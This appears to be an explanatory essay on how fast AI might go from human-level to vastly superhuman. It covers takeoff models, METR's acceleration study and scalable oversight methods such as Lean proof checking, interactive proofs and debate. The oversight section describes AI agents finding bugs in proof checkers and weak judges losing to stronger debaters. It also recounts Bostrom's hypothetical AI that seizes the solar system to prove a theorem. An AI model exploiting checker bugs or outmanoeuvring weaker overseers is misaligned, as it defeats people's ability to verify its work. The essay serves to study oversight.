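These limits show that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from them whether any particular feat is possible. For example, we can't tell from the table whether an AI could cure ageing.

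Physical limits allow for abilities well above human level. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts, roughly what a brain uses, could in principle allow 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. No existing computer comes close to that rate on 20 watts. The speed of light is a tighter constraint on very fast minds. A signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to get halfway round the Earth. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would feel like about 18 hours, so copies of it on opposite sides of the world could not work together closely.

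Prediction runs into trouble sooner, because in a chaotic system small errors grow. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely would then extend the useful forecast by

2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days

and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. In practice the smallest errors grow fastest, so the gain would be smaller still. A superintelligence might therefore predict the weather, or an economy with similar dynamics, only somewhat further ahead than people can. It might not need to, though. A farmer who can't predict a frost can still build a greenhouse.

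Limits from computational complexity are the least certain, because many of them are conjectures. One of the most important is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Suppose a planner has n yes-or-no decisions to make and a long list of conditions to meet. Each condition names an answer to three of the decisions and is met if the planner chooses at least one of those answers. The planner wants to know whether any combination of answers meets every condition. Trying them all takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 decisions. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis every method's running time must grow exponentially in the worst case, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

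Computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for more than two decades and used it to argue that many other problems were hard. OpenAI's system refuted it in October 2026, and Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. Refuting the hypothesis also refuted a stronger version of it. Arguments that a task is beyond every possible AI because it would violate the hypothesis therefore no longer work.

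The difference can be enormous for large problems. For example, the hypothesis ruled out a running time of 2^√n, which for 100 decisions would be about 1,000 steps instead of 10³⁰. This formula is an illustration, not the running time of the new algorithms. The theorem is about how running time grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't guarantee that a given timetable or delivery route will be quicker to plan.

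The refutation also leaves open P versus NP, the more famous question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A method can take less than exponential time and still be much too slow to count as quick in this sense. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would apply only to the hardest cases, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do far better in practice than worst-case limits suggest. Chess programs, for instance, beat every human even though they can't search the game to its end.

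## Forecasting the time from slight to vast superiority

Most AI forecasts give a date when AI will pass human level, but how long it will then take to become vastly superhuman is a separate question. Two forecasters might both expect AI to outperform the best individual scientists in 2028, but one might expect it to outperform the entire scientific community six months later and the other 20 years later. If the interval is six months, governments will have hardly any time to respond to slightly superhuman AI before vastly superhuman AI exists.

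The date depends on how quickly current systems are improving, which researchers can measure. But the interval depends mostly on how much AI will speed up AI research once it does that research as well as people do, and nobody has seen that happen yet.

The date when AI takes over AI research may still help predict the interval from slight to vast superiority. Greenblatt points out in an article for Redwood Research that if this happens soon, AI must have been improving fast just beforehand, and extrapolating that faster pace gives a shorter interval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, isn't sure, because a late date could also lead to a short interval. If AI takes decades to get there, companies will by then own vast amounts of computing power, and whatever method finally works could use all of it at once.

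### Early surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of researchers, and 170 people replied. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents then assumed that such a machine existed and estimated the chance that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years. The medians were 10% and 75%.

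Katja Grace and colleagues asked a similar pair of questions in 2016 and got replies from 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They set a much higher starting point, at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching that point within 45 years. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching it.

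The two surveys got the same 10% for very different gaps in ability. A machine that beats workers at every task is already far ahead of one that matches a typical person at most professions, so it should need less time to become vastly superhuman. The surveys had different respondents, but the match suggests that 10% meant something like "unlikely but possible" rather than an estimate based on the size of the gap. Wording also has a large effect on when respondents expect human-level AI. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation.

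### Software that improves software

More recent forecasters have tried to calculate the interval. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a company that uses AI to do all its AI research with a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which improve the software further. They count software as having doubled when the improvement is worth as much as having twice as many copies of the AI.

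Whether this loop speeds up depends on a number r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. In the simplest version, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research in a month. Each doubling of software then doubles the workforce, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

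2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research from twice the workforce, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the whole series takes

4 + 2.8 + 2 + 1.4 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 14 months

and in those 14 months software doubles infinitely many times. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the doublings take 4 months, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 and so on.

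Davidson and Houlden's own version is more gradual, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and compete for the same chips. Doubling the workforce multiplies its output by only 2^p. Their middle assumptions make p about 0.3, so twice as many researchers get 1.23 times as much done, and the ratio between one doubling time and the next becomes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

The totals below again start from a first doubling of 4 months:

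| r | Ratio if p = 1 | Total time if p = 1 | Ratio if p = 0.3 | Total time if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 14 months | 0.90 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 37 months | 0.97 | Nearly 10 years |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | Unlimited | 1.09 | Unlimited |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, whatever p is, but a low p makes either change much less dramatic.

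Davidson and Houlden estimate r by starting with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They double that figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. Then they lower it to 3 because the company's researchers would have no new chips for experiments, to 1.7 because some past gains came from trying larger hardware for the first time, and to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse by 2030. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they estimate about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

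The early doubling for more capable models matters most. Without it, the same chain of adjustments ends well below 1, and progress slows down. Justifying the doubling requires an estimate of how many ordinary AI researchers one slightly better AI researcher is worth. The evidence for that estimate comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, none of which concern minds better than the best human.

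### Why the series stops

Real software cannot keep doubling forever. Davidson and Houlden point out that no program, however good, will ever make a pocket calculator perform like a top expert. They therefore put a ceiling on software and lower r by the same amount at each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit on AI training efficiency by comparing AI with human learning. A human brain does about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI that can automate AI research needs 10^28 operations to train, its training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched a person's. The brain is probably far from the limit too, because it sees little data for its size and spends much of its time on things unrelated to work. Davidson and Houlden estimate 6 to 16 further tenfold gains in efficiency, and acknowledge a fair amount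 of guesswork.

The other input is how much research speeds up at the start. They suppose that 30 AIs replace each human researcher, and that each AI thinks 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking, but with the same chips it would make software progress perhaps 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32 times. Software has recently doubled about every 3 months, so at 8 times that pace the first doubling would take about 11 days.

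With r at 1.2, p at 0.3 and the ceiling 40 doublings away, doublings get slightly shorter until the eighth, which takes 10 days. By then r has fallen below 1, and later doublings take longer. The 25th takes more than five weeks and ends at about the close of the first year. At the recent pace of software progress, 25 doublings would take about six years. But software accounts for only half of recent AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest, so that first year brings about as much AI progress as three years at the recent pace.

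Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values from across their ranges:

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 60% | 40% |
| 10 years or more | 20% | 10% |

Three years of AI progress in one year might not be enough to produce vastly superhuman AI. Davidson and Houlden place a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) about six years of ordinary progress beyond their starting point. A SIAR's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. In their middle case, AI would cover half that distance to a SIAR in the first year, and progress would then be slowing down. More chips would speed it up, but Davidson and Houlden deliberately left that increase out.

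### Coding, then taste, then takeoff

The SIAR milestone comes from the AI Futures Project's model, which divides AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI improves at coding until it becomes an Automated Coder, which means a company would rather do without its human programmers than without AI. In the second, AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher and becomes a SAR. In the third, AI does all the research into better AI and advances through SIAR and TED-AI to ASI.

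Taste in choosing experiments matters so much because chips limit how many a company can run. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a month, and 5 would teach it something useful if a typical researcher chose them, compared with 20 if the best researcher did. Once coding is automatic, writing code faster no longer helps, because chips still limit the number of experiments. Choosing experiments as well as the best researcher would still quadruple what the company learns.

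The AI Futures Project asks whether better research taste could sustain a takeoff without more chips or better coding. The answer depends on how much more the best researcher gets from each experiment than the median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With middle estimates, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone isn't enough. In 38% of simulations, though, each doubling is quicker than the last.

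Compute also grows in this model, so a fast takeoff can happen without that loop. When the project published these results in December 2025, one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, gave a 30% chance of going from Automated Coder to ASI in less than a year and 60% in less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production, and because AI researchers could switch to work that needs fewer experiments. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accounted for the time it takes to train a new AI model on improved software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

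So far, taste looks like one of AI's weaker points. In November 2026 METR, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do, published results that included tasks requiring judgement. It had asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

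### Greenblatt's first year

Greenblatt tried to describe what a company would have one year after AI took over its research. The estimate starts with about 20,000 AI researchers, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human in the field and working 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt multiplies the speedups from never having to stop (3x), thinking faster (5x), coordinating better (2x) and handing easy steps to a quicker model (2x) to get 60, then rounds down to 50.

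The median guess in Redwood Research's article is that the first year would then bring about five years' worth of ordinary progress, or six tenfold gains in effective compute. Each of these gives 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations of ability:

copies: 20,000 × 3⁶ ≈ 15 million

speed: 50 × 1.25⁶ ≈ 190 times human speed

ability in AI research: −0.5 + 6 × 1.2 = 6.7 standard deviations above the best human

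In other fields, the AI starts one standard deviation below the best human and ends 6.2 standard deviations above. Greenblatt rounds the results to 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, which together do as much work as 4 billion people. Each copy is also far better than the best human expert, so the collection would easily outcompete the rest of the world at thinking. It would be vastly superhuman a year after its members were roughly level with the best people.

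The result depends heavily on the number of tenfold gains, so it is worth repeating the sum with half as many:

| | At the start | After three tenfold gains | After six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 540,000 | 15 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 98 times | 190 times |
| Work done, in people | 1 million | 53 million | 2.8 billion |
| AI research, in standard deviations from the best human | −0.5 | 3.1 | 6.7 |

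Davidson and Houlden's middle case produces roughly three tenfold gains in a year. The AI would do the work of 53 million people rather than billions, which would still put it far beyond any research organisation.

Greenblatt gets a similar gain by measuring progress in multiples of the gap between a company's median researcher and its best. If each gap is 3 standard deviations and takes two years of ordinary progress to cross, five years of progress add 7.5 standard deviations. Both methods assume the same five years of progress, so their agreement supports the way they convert progress into ability but isn't evidence for how fast progress will happen.

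### The pace at Anthropic

Until late 2026, forecasters using these models had little evidence that AI was speeding up AI research by a large factor. On 5 November, METR published a study of whether this was happening at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the investigators worked there for over eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews with staff, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

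The published figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of

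1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

from AI alone.

Outsiders can't check the guess of 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Acceleration can also have causes other than AI research by AI. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR accepted that such causes probably contributed in late 2025, but thought that by October 2026 they explained only a small part of the acceleration.

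A doubling of overall progress implies that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so software must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers' work is in turn only one input to better software, and experiments are the other. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so that work must have sped up by

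2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times

Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra estimates the current speed-up at around 10 times, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12 times.

Earlier estimates were much lower. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI in the spring, they typically said that it had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, and METR suspected that even this was too high. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as letting its staff work four times as fast. So either the speed-up grew severalfold in about half a year, or one of the later figures is too high. Cotra's square assumes that thinking and experiments matter equally. If thinking mattered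 more, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

The result surprised specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it should not have surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

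### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's study came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that a TED-AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the group's earliest SAR forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

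The August model had missed badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several simpler methods alongside the model:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
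| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up researchers, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each further gain on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

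The methods share much of their evidence, so their apparent agreement should count for less. Several rely on METR's study or on Anthropic's own data, and one mistake there would shift their estimates together. The earliest date is the least reliable because it uses only runs that were very unlikely under the August model, and those runs may be unusual in other ways too. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the SAR arrived later. They haven't settled why the model was wrong.

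The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, had a takeoff during 2027. In December 2025, a new model put fully automated coding, the first stage of takeoff, in about 2032 on one set of assumptions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his own median for that stage from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

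Forecasters have recently erred more by underestimating AI progress than by overestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

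Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the AI Futures Project has now gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even with no attempt to slow down. Mowshowitz's reason is that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates a lot. The table of doubling times also shows this, since raising r from 1.2 to 2 cuts the total from nearly ten years to 40 months.

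All of these odds are for the earlier stages, since a SAR only has to match the best human researcher in one field, and a TED-AI only has to match top experts in the rest. Someone who accepts every November forecast could still expect progress from TED-AI to vastly superhuman AI to take a decade. To expect a short interval, they also have to accept something like Greenblatt's first year.

### What could slow the climb

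*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, discusses several frictions that could slow AI progress after human level, including shortages of computing power and data, ideas that get harder to find, and the need for experiments in the physical world. Some of the same frictions are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024).

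Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find in almost every field. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Davidson and Houlden accept this, and r measures how strong the effect is. They reply that the number of chip researchers grew slowly, while a company whose AI does the research gets a larger workforce with every improvement. Thorstad's argument works only if r is below 1, and they give that about a 40% chance. They cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as sceptical that a software explosion would last for more than one tenfold gain. On Greenblatt's figures, one tenfold gain adds 1.2 standard deviations, which would make AI slightly superhuman and leave it at that level until companies had more chips.

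Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvement. Chess programs, for example, gained roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. This is a good objection to anyone who expects ability to rise in proportion to compute, but Greenblatt already assumes a steady return of 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold gain. Ability rises quickly in that projection because six tenfold gains arrive in one year instead of five.

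Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. Few technologies have grown at an accelerating rate for a long time, so a claim that AI will do so is unusual. METR's study provides some evidence, but only for about a year of faster progress, and METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. However, AI wouldn't have to accelerate forever to become vastly superhuman. If Greenblatt is right, a millionfold gain in effective compute would be enough.

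Chips may be the tightest bottleneck. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, name two difficulties, that many experiments need a great deal of computing power and that training a new model from scratch takes months, but they think AI could find ways around both. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing chips. Under their middle assumptions, 100 times as many researchers make progress about 4 times as fast, and 10,000 times as many about 16 times as fast. If experiments are indispensable, that assumption fails at some point, because a company with enough chips for ten large experiments a month can run only ten, however many researchers plan them. AI researchers questioned for *AI 2027* expected to be only 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. Their answer suggests that research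 could get by with far fewer chips, but it is a guess about a tenfold change, and Davidson and Houlden's model multiplies thinking by 900.

Months of training are also hard to reconcile with a forecast in which software doubles every ten days. Most of those doublings would have to come from improvements that don't need a new model, or training would have to become much faster. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI uses some of its gains to shorten training, and their broad conclusions held.

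Data is harder to model. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling it properly would lengthen forecasts a little, at least where artificial data is a poor substitute for real data. Kokotajlo thinks two weaknesses of current AI are especially plausible obstacles: it needs far more examples than people do, and it doesn't keep learning on the job. Either could take a few years or much longer to overcome, though he also thinks AI might automate most AI research despite them.

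Physical experiments hardly slow AI research because it takes place on computers, so a SAR could improve itself without a laboratory. They matter more for the wider range of abilities that ASI requires. If an AI can learn what it needs to know about growing tissue or running a chip factory only by doing the work, it can't become far better than people at these tasks just by thinking. The interval could therefore be short in AI research and mathematics and much longer in medicine or manufacturing. Robots and automated factories would shorten it, but they take time to build. Lifland expects automated chip design and production to lag behind software, though a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference.

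## Judging which kinds of oversight still work

How well people can oversee an AI depends on what it produces as well as on how capable it is. A computer can check a formal proof no matter who or what found it, but nobody has a comparable way to check advice on reforming a health service. For work between those extremes, researchers are developing scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let people or weaker AIs supervise more capable systems. If AI goes from slightly to vastly superhuman in a year or two, people will have little time to find out which of these methods still work.

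### Certifying the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

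Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no paper. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish. Checking a formal proof means following every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). That usually takes far too many steps to do by hand, so a program called the kernel does it and rejects any step that breaks the rules.

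Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask before trusting a theorem because Lean accepts it, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it |
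| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | It is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Most of the machine checks took less than a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs them as they finished on 20 November. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and Lean's kernel had checked every file by about 18:17. A separately written kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof at 19:05, after running for 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, accepted it at 21:19, after 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

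Using several checkers matters because any one of them can have a bug. In July, Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof that exploited a bug, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes starting work at the end of that month on what became con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The computer that runs con-leche could still introduce an error, so Breitner also had it translated into another programming language, Rust. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, considers it very unlikely that the same bug would affect both versions.

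Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland used Claude to run the checks. This would be a serious weakness if there were no other checks, but other people wrote several of the kernels, in different languages, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the tests. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then worked with Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of its original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels had accepted the short version too by 26 November.

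Checking a formal proof doesn't get harder as its author gets more capable, because the time it takes depends on the proof's length and the kinds of steps in it. A vastly superhuman AI's proof would take no longer to check than a similar proof by a student. The remaining worry is that a more capable AI would be better at finding bugs in the checkers. De Moura says AI agents are already very effective at this, which is why Lean now comes with four additional kernels.

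Checking a proof by reading it is much slower than checking it by computer. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. Mathematicians were still working through it after computers had certified an argument more than 250 times as long.

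### What a checked proof doesn't settle

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him, but he still has to work to understand it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. So far, it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in ordinary mathematical language without proving any of them outright.

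A kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In his example, a, b and c are "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as properly written, although nobody could prove it.

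The opposite mistake is to prove something true but less interesting. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume that the computer had checked the main result.

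The Riemann hypothesis is unusually safe from this problem. Its formal statement takes only a few lines, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave it more than a year before anyone had a proof. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked all those definitions. The capability gap matters here too, because an AI far beyond human mathematicians might state its best theorems using concepts that no person has mastered.

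Outside mathematics, people also have to decide whether they are asking for the right thing. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once a statement is correct, it hardly matters what its proof contains, so AI could prove that software meets its specification. Suppose an AI proves that an insulin pump will never deliver more than 10 units an hour. If a patient can safely have only 5, the pump is dangerous even though the proof is valid.

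In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing machinery to do it (recounted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Buzzard's four tests cover only the proof, so this AI's proof could pass all of them even though what the AI did to get it was dangerous.

### Questioning a stronger prover

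A weak judge can sometimes check an answer without seeing a full proof, by asking the right questions. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million times, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

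Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It has a verifier with limited abilities and a prover who may be unlimited, and Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. It also works for calculations much too long for the verifier to repeat. Take a formula with two variables:

f(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2xy

If each variable can be 0 or 1, the four values of f are 1, 1, 4 and 6, and the total is 12. Suppose that a dishonest prover says it is 14. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, written as a formula in x. The true answer is

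f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 2 + 8x

which is 2 when x is 0 and 10 when x is 1. These add up to 12, so sending the true formula would expose the lie. The prover must send a false one, such as 2 + 10x, whose values add up to 14.

The verifier now picks a random value of x from a large range, say 7. The false formula gives 72, while the true one gives 58. The prover has to defend 72 as the sum of f(7, 0) and f(7, 1), and again has to send a false formula, such as 22 + 28y. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, for which the false formula gives 162. The verifier then computes f(7, 5) directly and gets 92, which shows that the prover lied.

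A lying prover goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a value at which the true and false formulas agree. The formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so with a billion values to choose from, the chance of this in any round is at most one in a billion. With 100 variables, the full sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one direct calculation. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most one in ten million.

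As with formal proofs, a smarter prover has no advantage, here because the verifier makes random choices that no prover can predict. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. But the question has to be mathematically exact, and nobody knows how to write "Is this new drug worth its side effects?" as a mathematical problem.

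### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei adapted interactive proofs to ordinary questions in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers, each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie will be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

Two debaters can help a judge settle a question that a single adviser could not practically prove. To prove that White can force a win from some chess position, a single adviser would have to give an answer to every possible reply by Black, which could fill more books than exist. Two perfect players can instead play the game out, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, in theory, a judge watching perfect debaters could settle the same huge class of problems as in Shamir's theorem. With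 a single written argument, the judge could settle only questions whose answers have a short, checkable proof.

Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture and identified 59% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. When two AIs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to support different answers, the judge identified 89%.

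Experiments with language have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used longer exchanges between people who had read the text. Judges who hadn't read it were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert who might have been assigned the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues replaced the experts with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024):

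| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

In these experiments, the debaters' main advantage was information the judge lacked, and they could share it through quotations that were easy to assess. A vastly superhuman AI would also be better at reasoning from the same facts. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of advantage in 2024 by having weak models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for a wrong answer. But when the debaters had no extra information, as in mathematics questions, the judges didn't reliably do better with debate than alone. Engels and colleagues found that at a 400-point Elo gap in general ability, the weaker side succeeded in 52% of debates but in only 9–14% of three other oversight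 games, and these rates fell further against stronger systems.

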